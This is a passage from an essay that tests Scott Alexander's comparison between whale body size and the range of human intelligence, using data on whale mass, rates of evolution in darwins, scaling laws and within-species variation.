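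Humans didn't always dominate other species either. One reader quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That probably understates what hunters with fire and spears could do. Still, they had far less power than we do, though their brains were about the same size as ours. Power over other species is therefore a poor measure of individual intelligence.

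Yudkowsky saw the fact that only one species has our abilities as evidence against diminishing returns. If each improvement had been harder than the last, he argued, other species should have had time to catch up, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over the "poison niche". But Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, came close to catching up before they died out. Other extinct relatives had brains between a chimpanzee's and ours in size. Observing them could have shown whether ability rose smoothly or jumped, but they left only bones, tools and traces of their DNA.

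## The size of whales on a linear and on a log scale

Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex, "Maybe what whales are to size, humans are to brainpower." He used the comparison to make a very wide range of human intelligence seem less absurd. He wrote that most of the variation in animal size is among whales, and that the Indian Ocean and Atlantic subspecies of blue whale differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do. He thought that greater size evolves quickly once a niche rewards it and the body plan can be scaled up, and that a horse-like ancestor became whales in a couple of million years.

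### Blue whales, elephants and bacteria

*How Large Should Whales Be?* (Clauset, 2013) gives the blue whale's mass as 175,000 kg, nearly 30 times that of an African elephant, which implies about 6,000 kg for the elephant. The smallest of the cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) weighs 37.5 kg. A typical bacterium has a volume of about one cubic micrometre, so at the density of water its mass is about 10^−15 kg.

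Clauset's blue whale is an unusually heavy one. Average adults weigh roughly 91,000 kg in the pygmy subspecies of the Indian Ocean, 106,000 kg in the northern subspecies and 121,000 kg in the Antarctic one. (These are midpoints of published averages, which differ between males and females.)

| Gap | Difference | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium to elephant | 6,000 kg | 6 × 10^18 | 18.8 |
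| Pygmy to northern blue whale | 15,000 kg | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Pygmy to Antarctic blue whale | 30,000 kg | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| Mouse (20 g) to elephant | 6,000 kg | 300,000 | 5.5 |
| Elephant to largest blue whales | 169,000 kg | 29 | 1.5 |

In kilograms, Alexander is right that the two blue whale subspecies differ more than a bacterium and an elephant do. The whales differ by about two and a half times an elephant's mass, while the bacterium's mass is so small that replacing it with a mouse would barely change the comparison. On a log scale he is wrong, because the gap between the bacterium and the elephant is nearly 300 times as large as the gap between the whales.

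The mouse, the elephant and the blue whale show the same reversal. On a linear scale, the step from elephant to blue whale is 28 times the step from mouse to elephant. On a log scale, the step from mouse to elephant is nearly four times the step from elephant to blue whale.

Large differences in kilograms are common among very heavy animals. A newborn blue whale gains about 90 kg a day, so it puts on an elephant's weight in under ten weeks. Within the Antarctic subspecies, females outweigh males by 18,000 kg on average, the weight of three elephants.

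Alexander's claim also depends on which whales he compares. Northern blue whales off the Pacific coast of North America average about 94,000 kg, only half an elephant's weight more than the pygmy subspecies. The claim depends on measuring size by weight as well. Adult females average 21.3 m in the pygmy subspecies and 21 to 24 m in the North Atlantic, a difference of less than 3 m. An African elephant is longer than that, so the claim fails for length even when we subtract one length from the other.

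Whether his broader statement, that most variation in size lies among whales, is true also depends on the scale. On a linear scale, the range from the smallest cetacean to the largest blue whale is nearly 175,000 kg, more than 99.9% of the range from a bacterium to a blue whale. On a log scale, cetaceans cover 3.7 of the 20.2 orders of magnitude, or 18%. They cover slightly less than half of the log range even among mammals, the smallest of which is a 2-gram shrew.

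### From the first whales to the blue whale

The oldest known whales lived about 50 million years ago, in what is now Pakistan and India. They had four legs and were about the size of a wolf. Calling them "horse-like" is a little misleading, because they were even-toed hoofed mammals, like cattle and hippopotamuses, and horses are odd-toed.

Getting from there to the blue whale took about 25 times as long as Alexander's couple of million years. *Baleen boom and bust* (Marx and Fordyce, 2015) dates the origin of baleen whales, the group that includes the blue whale, to about 38 million years ago. They began to filter food from the water in bulk between 30 and 23 million years ago. According to *Insights into body size variation in cetaceans*, the last common ancestor of baleen and toothed whales was about as big as a bottlenose dolphin. Baleen whales then grew, while toothed whales generally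 shrank, with the sperm whale as an exception.

Alexander's figure fits the final stage better. Slater, Goldbogen and Pyenson (2017), in *Independent evolution of baleen whale gigantism linked to Plio-Pleistocene ocean dynamics*, fitted several models of evolution to the body lengths of living and extinct baleen whales. In the best model, body length at first wandered up and down with no overall direction, then wandered with a strong tendency to increase. The change came within the last 4.5 million years, with a best estimate of only 310,000 years ago. Whales longer than 10 m evolved separately in several lineages, and at about the same time most of the small species died out.

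The date of this change is uncertain because very few good whale fossils survive from the last three million years, and only 19% of the fossils in the global sample come from the south, where whales tended to be larger. In *Giant baleen whales emerged from a cold southern cradle*, Rule, Duncan and colleagues (2023) described pieces of jaw from an Australian cliff. They came from a whale about 9 m long that lived between 21 and 16 million years ago, the largest baleen whale known from that period. Rule and colleagues concluded that baleen whales had been getting larger gradually since about 16 million years ago. They accept that the ice ages may have added a late burst of growth, but think this happened mainly in the north.

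*Perucetus*, an extinct whale that lived about 39 million years ago, complicates both accounts. An early estimate put its average mass at 180 tonnes, similar to that of the largest blue whales, but studies published in 2024 disputed that figure, which came from an incomplete skeleton. If that estimate were right, one lineage of whales would have become gigantic within about 11 million years of the first whales. That is still several times as long as Alexander allowed.

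### The fastest growth in mammals

In *The maximum rate of mammal evolution*, Evans, Jones and colleagues (2012) looked for the fastest large changes in body mass over the last 70 million years. They measured time in generations because mice go through many more of them in a million years than elephants do.

| Increase in body mass | Land mammals | Whales |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.6 million generations | 1.1 million generations |
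| 1,000-fold | 5.1 million generations | 3 million generations |
| 5,000-fold | 10 million generations | 5 million generations |

If the first whales weighed about 50 kg, the largest blue whales are 3,500 times as heavy. By these figures, that much growth takes at least three to five million generations. For that many generations to fit into two million years, each would have to last between five and eight months, but blue whales don't breed until they are about ten years old.

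Whales grew faster than any other mammals in the study, and primates grew the slowest. "It's a bit of a mystery," Alistair Evans told National Geographic, adding that it seems very difficult for an animal to stay a primate and get big.

Evolving a larger body also takes much longer than evolving a smaller one. According to the University of Bristol's *Mouse to elephant?*, a mouse-sized animal would take 24 million generations to reach the size of an elephant, but the very large decreases that produce dwarf species take only 100,000. Size can briefly change much faster within a single species, but those rates don't last in the fossil record. If they did, a mouse could become as big as an elephant in 200,000 generations, according to Live Science's *Evolution Shrinks Mammals Quickly, But They're Slow to Grow*.

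### Whale bodies and human brains in darwins

To compare the growth of whales with the growth of human brains, we need a unit that works for both tonnes and grams. In 1949, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin, which is a change by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years. If a trait goes from x₁ to x₂ in t million years, its rate in darwins is

(ln x₂ − ln x₁) / t,

a formula that biologists still use, for instance in *Genetic data from the extinct giant rat from Tenerife (Canary Islands)*. A trait that grows at one darwin doubles every 690,000 years. Because the darwin depends on ratios, it is a speed on a log scale.

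About 3.2 million years ago, our ancestors' brains weighed around 400 g, and ours weigh about 1,350 g. The rate is therefore

(ln 1,350 − ln 400) / 3.2 = 1.22 / 3.2 = 0.38 darwins.

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) found a similar rate, 0.42, by fitting a line to 233 fossil skulls. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes a tripling over four million years, which is a rate of 0.27.

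For whales, the answer depends on the period. The table uses a 25-metre blue whale for the two later periods and converts lengths to masses by cubing them, because Slater and colleagues report that length rises with the cube root of mass.

| Change | Time | Growth in mass | Orders of magnitude | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First whales to largest blue whales | 50 million years | 3,500-fold | 3.5 | 0.16 darwins |
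| Baleen whales from 9 to 25 m (gradual account) | 16 million years | 21-fold | 1.3 | 0.19 darwins |
| Baleen whales from 10 to 25 m (late account) | 4.5 million years | 16-fold | 1.2 | 0.61 darwins |
| Human brain | 3.2 million years | 3.4-fold | 0.53 | 0.38 darwins |

Over their whole history, whales' bodies grew less than half as fast as human brains did, but they grew for about 16 times as long and so covered nearly seven times as many orders of magnitude. Baleen whales grew faster than human brains did over the last 4.5 million years if Slater and colleagues are right about that period, but not if Rule and colleagues are right.

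Human brains grew faster than whales when time is counted in generations. If a generation is 25 years, as Gingerich assumes, human brains took about 128,000 generations to grow 3.4-fold. At the rate of the fastest hundredfold increase in whale size, a 3.4-fold increase would have taken about 290,000 generations.

These comparisons aren't quite fair, because rates of evolution look faster over shorter periods. The pygmy blue whale split from the Antarctic subspecies about 20,000 years ago and is now about a quarter lighter. Its weight fell at 14 darwins, a much faster change than any in the table. Over millions of years, periods of growth, shrinkage and no change average out to a much slower rate. If a human brain kept growing at 0.38 darwins for 50 million years, as long as whales have existed, it would weigh about 71,000 tonnes.

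The human brain grew unevenly. Gingerich found little change between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change again until 700,000 years ago, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago, followed by a slight decline. The two periods of growth lasted about 1.2 million years in total. If nearly all the growth happened in those periods, the brain grew at about one darwin during them. That is faster than the late growth of baleen whales in the table, although whales may also have had periods of little change.

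Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil skulls and described a smoother process. After allowing for body mass and for how the species were related, they found that brains grew gradually within each species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. Gingerich used brain size alone and followed one broad lineage, so the two studies measure different things, but both show rapid growth in the last several hundred thousand years.

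Whether the human brain grew unusually fast depends on the comparison. Venditti and colleagues found an exceptional rate of change in relative brain size on the human branch of the mammal family tree. But Gingerich estimated that brain size changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. The long-term rate was more than a thousand times lower, because most of the short-term changes cancelled out. *Evolving a Field* calls the idea that human brains evolved especially quickly a widespread and appealing intuition, and argues that researchers need to test it against models of how fast traits normally change. The human brain stands out more for how long it kept growing than for how fast it changed in any one generation.

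### What made whales large and what stops them

A land animal that doubles in length and keeps its shape puts twice the load on each square centimetre of its leg bones, because its mass grows faster than their cross-section. Whales avoid this problem because water supports their weight, and Evans and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why whales evolved large bodies faster than land mammals did.

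Buoyancy explains why whales can be large but not why they need to be. According to McClain (2018), most earlier explanations held that the sea freed mammals from the limits of life on land. William Gearty, Jonathan Payne and Craig McClain compared the sizes of aquatic and land mammals and concluded nearly the opposite, that life in water restricts size more tightly than life on land does and pushes mammals towards large bodies.

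Heat loss sets the lower limit on the size of aquatic mammals. Water carries heat away much faster than air, and a small animal has a lot of surface for its mass. Payne told Stanford University (2018) that below a certain size, a mammal in water can't eat enough to replace the heat it loses. Otters are smaller than the trend predicts, perhaps because many spend much of their lives on land.

Clauset put the minimum body mass for a mammal that lives entirely in water at about 7 kg, compared with 2 g on land. In his model, species give rise to new species that are slightly larger or smaller, but never below the minimum. Larger size brings short-term advantages but raises the long-term risk of extinction. The model already accounted for the sizes of land mammals. With the minimum raised to 7 kg, it also predicted the sizes of living cetaceans, up to and including the blue whale.

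That is an impressive result for a change to one number, but the fossils fit it less well. Slater and colleagues point out that most explanations of this kind predict giants early in the history of whales, whereas the largest baleen whales appeared late. Heat loss can explain why there are no mouse-sized whales, but it has been the same for 50 million years, so it can't explain why baleen whales became giants when they did.

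Slater and colleagues suggest that a change in the food supply favoured large whales. From about three million years ago, stronger seasonal winds brought more nutrient-rich water up from the deep along some coasts, which produced dense but scattered patches of prey. Dense patches matter more to a filter feeder than the total amount of food in the sea, because it uses energy on each mouthful of water, however little prey the water contains. Large whales can also travel efficiently between patches and need less food per kilogram while they wait for the next one. Small whales would have struggled to compete. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits the idea that the ice ages disrupted coastal habitats, which Slater and colleagues couldn't rule out.

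Feeding also helps to explain why baleen whales outgrew toothed whales. Gearty says in Stanford University's *Stanford researchers learn why aquatic mammals need to be big, but not too big* that the sperm whale seems to be about as large as a whale can get without a new adaptation. Toothed whales chase individual prey, while baleen whales filter prey in bulk, which takes much less energy. The largest blue whales weigh about four times as much as a 45-tonne sperm whale, so filter feeding added roughly 0.6 orders of magnitude to whales' maximum weight. *In search of the origin of crown Mysticeti* cites work by Jeremy Goldbogen and colleagues for the view that feeding strategy and efficiency were probably the main cause of baleen whales' great size.

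Blue whales and their close relatives feed by lunging. They speed up, open their mouths, take in an enormous volume of water and push it out through the baleen, which traps the krill. *Fast and Furious*, a study of lunge-feeding whales, found that the energy gained from a lunge rises with body length to the power 2.86, while the energy spent rises to the power 2.07. For a whale twice as long, this means

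2^2.86 = 7.3 times the gain for 2^2.07 = 4.2 times the cost,

or about 1.7 times as much energy gained for each unit spent. As long as there is enough krill, a longer whale gets a better return.

This advantage doesn't continue forever. *Metabolic Expenditures of Lunge Feeding Rorquals Across Scale* estimated that smaller lunge feeders need about 20 times their resting power to engulf a mouthful, similar to a trained human athlete, while the largest need about 30 times, similar to a dog or horse at its maximum. *Rorqual Lunge-Feeding Energetics Near and Away from the Kinematic Threshold* calculated that the gain in efficiency from greater length reverses somewhere between 33 and 40 m. The longest reliably measured blue whales are about 30 m long. A 33 m whale would weigh about a third more than a 30 m one, and a 40 m whale about 2.4 times as much, so even at the higher figure the gain reverses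 less than 0.4 orders of magnitude above the mass of the largest blue whales.

Gearty and colleagues' conclusion that the sea allows a narrower range of sizes than the land also depends on using a log scale. Living land mammals span about 6.5 orders of magnitude, from a 2-gram shrew to a 6,000-kilogram elephant, while cetaceans span only 3.7. In kilograms, however, the cetacean range is 29 times as wide as the range on land.

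## What carries over from body size to intelligence

Alexander's brief comparison with whales contains a four-step argument. First, a lineage enters a niche that rewards some trait. Second, the lineage has a design that evolution can enlarge. Third, it surpasses all other animals in that trait. Fourth, its members come to differ from each other in that trait by more than all the animals below them do. If each step holds for intelligence as well as for size, the human range could be as wide as Hofstadter thought.

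### A niche that rewards the trait

Biologists have measured what a large body earns a whale. For *Why whales are big but not bigger* (2019), Goldbogen, Cade and colleagues attached sensors to animals ranging from porpoises to blue whales and estimated how much energy each gets from a single catch or mouthful. Among lunge-feeding baleen whales, the energy rises with body mass to the power 1.93. Among toothed whales, which catch prey one at a time, the power is 0.74. A lunge feeder with twice the mass therefore gets

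2^1.93 = 3.8 times as much energy per mouthful,

while a toothed whale with twice the mass gets only 1.7 times as much per catch. The explanation fits sharks too, since the largest filter-feeding sharks are bigger than the largest sharks that hunt single prey.

Nobody has a comparable measurement for intelligence, such as how many more children a slightly cleverer ancestor raised, and there is only one lineage to examine. Its fossils suggest that larger brains weren't always an advantage. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes growth from about 350 ml to an average of 1,499 ml over roughly seven million years, with long periods of no growth, whereas Püschel and colleagues found smoother growth.

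Some of our relatives also survived without large brains until quite recently. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of about 430 cm³, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's, yet it made sophisticated tools and lived until about 50,000 years ago.

### A design that evolution can enlarge

Even size doesn't grow for free, because of the square-cube law. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its measurements grow by different factors:

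| Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|
| Length | 2 |
| Skin area, lung area, cross-section of bones | 2² = 4 |
| Volume and mass | 2³ = 8 |
| Load on each square centimetre of bone | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |

To restore the original load, the leg bones need eight times their original cross-section, so they must be 2.8 times as thick instead of twice as thick. They are also twice as long, so they weigh 16 times as much in an animal that weighs only eight times as much. If they made up 10% of the animal's weight at first, they make up 20% after one doubling, 40% after two and 80% after three, even without counting the load that the extra bone adds.

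Haldane, in *On Being the Right Size* (1926), applied the law to a giant ten times as tall as a man. The giant would weigh 1,000 times as much, but his bones would have only 100 times the cross-section, so each square inch of bone would carry ten times the load. A human thigh bone breaks at about that load, so the giant would break his thighs at every step. A gazelle that grew large would need either short, thick legs like a rhinoceros, or a compressed body and slanting legs like a giraffe. The same problem applies to lungs and guts, whose surfaces have to supply a volume that grows faster than they do. Haldane concluded that higher animals are more complicated because they are larger, not the other way round.

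Whales don't have the problem with leg bones, but they still needed a new design. The largest lunge feeders take in 100% to 160% of their own body volume in water, and Goldbogen and colleagues found that their feeding structures grow faster than the rest of the animal. A dolphin enlarged to 30 m would still have to catch prey one at a time. The heart may set another limit. Savoca, Goldbogen and Pyenson mention a blue whale whose heart beat at nearly its maximum rate during ordinary feeding, though this was the first such measurement.

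The brain seems easier to enlarge, since primate brains gain neurons almost in proportion to their mass. But a larger brain has to give more of its space to wiring or let its regions become less directly connected. If every neuron connected to every other, 3.5 times as many neurons would need about 12 times as many connections. Real neurons connect to only a tiny fraction of the others, but the tradeoff remains. So even if evolution mostly repeated the same parts, we can't assume that ability grew in proportion to their number.

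### A lead in size and a lead in ability

Alexander's comparison uses body mass, and the blue whale is the heaviest animal. Humans don't have the heaviest brains, so their lead must be in ability, and even for bodies, size can be a poor guide to what an animal can do.

Haldane's example was jumping. An animal of mass m needs energy mgh to jump to height h, where g is the strength of gravity. If muscle makes up the same share of every animal and each gram of it supplies the same energy, the energy available is km for some constant k. The height is then

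h = km ÷ mg = k ÷ g,

and the animal's mass cancels out. Haldane put a flea's jump at about two feet and a man's at about five. A man weighs roughly 100 million times as much as a flea, so a gap of eight orders of magnitude in mass shrinks to 0.4 orders of magnitude in the height of the jump.

Male and female sperm whales are a less extreme example. Females stop growing at about 10.6 m and males at about 16 m (McClain, Balk and colleagues, 2015, *Sizing ocean giants*). If mass rises with the cube of length, males weigh 3.4 times as much, almost exactly the ratio of a human brain to a chimpanzee's. (In *Estimating Total Body Lipid Store of Free‐Ranging Whales In Vivo*, the volume of sperm whales rose with length to the power 2.88, close to the cube.) Both sexes nevertheless live by diving for squid, though the males range into much colder water. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether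 having 3.5 times as much brain makes a large or a small difference.

### Variation within one species

Whales, dolphins and porpoises comprise about ninety species, but humans are only one living species, so the fair comparison is with variation within a single whale species. Whaling records are the best source for blue whales, although whalers preferred large animals and regulations forbade catching any shorter than 21.3 m. McClain and colleagues report that 95% of the whales caught were shorter than 27.1 m and the longest was 33.0 m. *Separating southern blue whale subspecies based on length frequencies* (Branch, Abubaker and colleagues, 2007) puts the average mature female at 21.0 m for the pygmy subspecies and 25.4 to 26.6 m for the Antarctic. Half of pygmy females are mature by 19.2 m, according to *Regional differences in length at sexual maturity for female blue whales*.

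The table also includes two Australian populations of bottlenose dolphin from *Morphological differences between coastal bottlenose dolphin (Tursiops aduncus) populations*. Each mass ratio is an estimate, calculated by cubing the ratio of lengths.

| Animals of the same species | Lengths | Mass ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult male dolphins in two populations | 2.02 and 2.46 m | 1.8 | 0.26 |
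| Blue whales at the legal minimum and at the 95th percentile of catches | 21.3 and 27.1 m | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| Fully grown female and male sperm whales | 10.6 and 16 m | 3.4 | 0.54 |
| Newly mature pygmy blue whale and longest blue whale caught | 19.2 and 33.0 m | 5.1 | 0.71 |

Adults of the same whale species differ in mass by a factor of about two, excluding extreme cases and differences between the sexes. This is slightly less than the ratio of 2.44 that Wechsler gave for human body weight.

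*How Humans Differ from Other Animals in Their Levels of Morphological Variation* (McKellar and Hendry, 2009) compared 99 human populations with 848 populations of 210 other species. It divided each population's standard deviation by its average so that large and small animals could be compared. Human weight varied about as much as weight does in a typical species, and human height varied less than body length does in more than 90% of species. Some anthropologists assume that people vary unusually much in body form, a claim that *Evolving a Field* calls unverified. Larger species also tended to vary slightly less for their size, so becoming larger than other animals doesn't seem to increase a species' relative variation.

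It does widen the variation in kilograms. A species that becomes a hundred times as heavy and keeps the same relative spread will vary by a hundred times as many kilograms. To see what this implies for Alexander's argument, suppose that the smallest adults of a species have 70% of the average value and the largest have 140%, a twofold range like that of blue whales. We can then apply the same spread to Antarctic blue whales and to his zoological IQ:

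| Quantity | Blue whales | Zoological IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the species | 121,000 kg | 100 |
| Animal below it | 6,000 kg (elephant) | 20 (chimpanzee) |
| Range within the species | 85,000 kg | 70 |
| Gap from the animal below to the average | 115,000 kg | 80 |

The range of mass among blue whales is much larger than an elephant's mass, as Alexander's argument requires, but smaller than the gap between the elephant and the average blue whale. If intelligence had the same spread among people, they would differ from each other by more than a chimpanzee's whole score but by less than the gap between a chimpanzee and the average person. Einstein would be 40 points above the human average, and the mouse would be 90 points below it.

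Alexander got a human range of 150 points by assuming that Einstein scores four times as high as the village idiot. The comparison between the human range and the gap below it depends on that assumption, which the whale case does not support.

### Subtracting kilograms and subtracting intelligence

This arithmetic works for whales because masses add up. McClain and colleagues explain that nobody has weighed a blue whale whole. Whalers added up the capacity of the cookers they had filled with pieces of the animal and allowed for lost blood, which gave 190 and 199 tonnes for the two heaviest. Their method worked because a whale weighs as much as all its pieces combined. For the same reason, an average Antarctic blue whale would balance about twenty elephants on a large enough pair of scales.

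Scientists can still disagree about a species' size. McClain, Webb and colleagues (2024) warn in *Navigating uncertainty in maximum body size in marine metazoans* that different methods often give different figures. But these disagreements are about the number of metres or kilograms, not about whether a kilogram is the same amount at both ends of the scale.

We know of no way to combine minds that would define equal units of intelligence. Five people who each solve 20% of the problems on an exam may together solve anything from 20% to 100%, depending on how many of the same problems they solve. Some kinds of work do add up, since two clerks can check twice as many invoices as one, but the number of invoices checked measures the work done rather than the clerks' intelligence.

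McKellar and Hendry's method also needs a true zero, which IQ lacks. So we can say whether people vary more than other animals in weight, but not whether they vary more in intelligence.

### Runners, bombs and vehicles

Grace's project AI Impacts took differences in running speed and height as weak evidence, by analogy, that people also differ widely in cognitive performance. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 m and four times as fast over a mile. Height commonly varies by a factor of about 1.5, and by about four at the extremes.

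Running shows that nearly identical bodies can perform very differently, although training accounts for some of the difference. But a horse can outrun the best sprinter, so running isn't evidence of how widely a species varies once it has surpassed all others. Height fits the opposite conclusion better, because it varies little in people compared with body length in other animals. The extremes of height also include people with serious medical conditions. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 m, needed leg braces to walk.

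Alexander's hydrogen bomb illustrates the second step of the whale argument, a design that is hard to find but easy to enlarge. In practice, adding fuel isn't quite enough, because a larger charge also needs a stronger trigger to compress and ignite it. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested the most powerful bomb ever exploded, which released about 50 megatons, about 3,300 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. It weighed about 27 tonnes, and the Soviet air force had to modify a bomber to carry it. The radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the energy, so that increase in energy gives about 15 times the radius.

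If people really are orders of magnitude more intelligent than chimpanzees, the bomb suggests how that could have happened quickly, but it isn't evidence that they are. Slate Star Codex infers from a huge human lead that intelligence is easy to scale up, though the size of that lead is the point in dispute.

Vehicles exceed animals in size by much more than whales exceed other animals. A loaded jumbo jet weighs about 400 tonnes, some 20,000 times as much as the heaviest flying birds. Haldane explained that an aeroplane four times as long weighs 64 times as much and has to fly twice as fast to stay up, so it needs 128 times the power. Engines can supply that much power for their weight but muscles can't, so birds can't grow as large as aeroplanes. The maximum size of animals therefore depends partly on what they are made of and how they feed, and a machine can exceed those limits. This supports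 Yudkowsky's view that intelligence may be able to go far beyond Einstein's, but it has no bearing on how far apart the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot are.

### How far whales and human brains left the common range

Whales show that a single lineage can leave the common range of animals quickly by evolutionary standards, and that the same departure can look enormous or slight depending on the scale. The largest blue whales extend the range of land mammals' body masses by 2,800% in kilograms but by 23% on a log scale.

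On a log scale, humans extend the range of primate brain volume roughly as much as whales extend the range of body size. Primate brains from the mouse lemur's (1.6 ml) to the chimpanzee's (368 ml) span 2.4 orders of magnitude in volume, and the human brain, at about 1,300 ml, extends that range by 0.55, or 23%, the same percentage as for whales. The exact match is a coincidence, since it depends on which animals mark the ends of each range. On a linear scale, humans extend the range by about 255%, and whales extend theirs by about eleven times as much.
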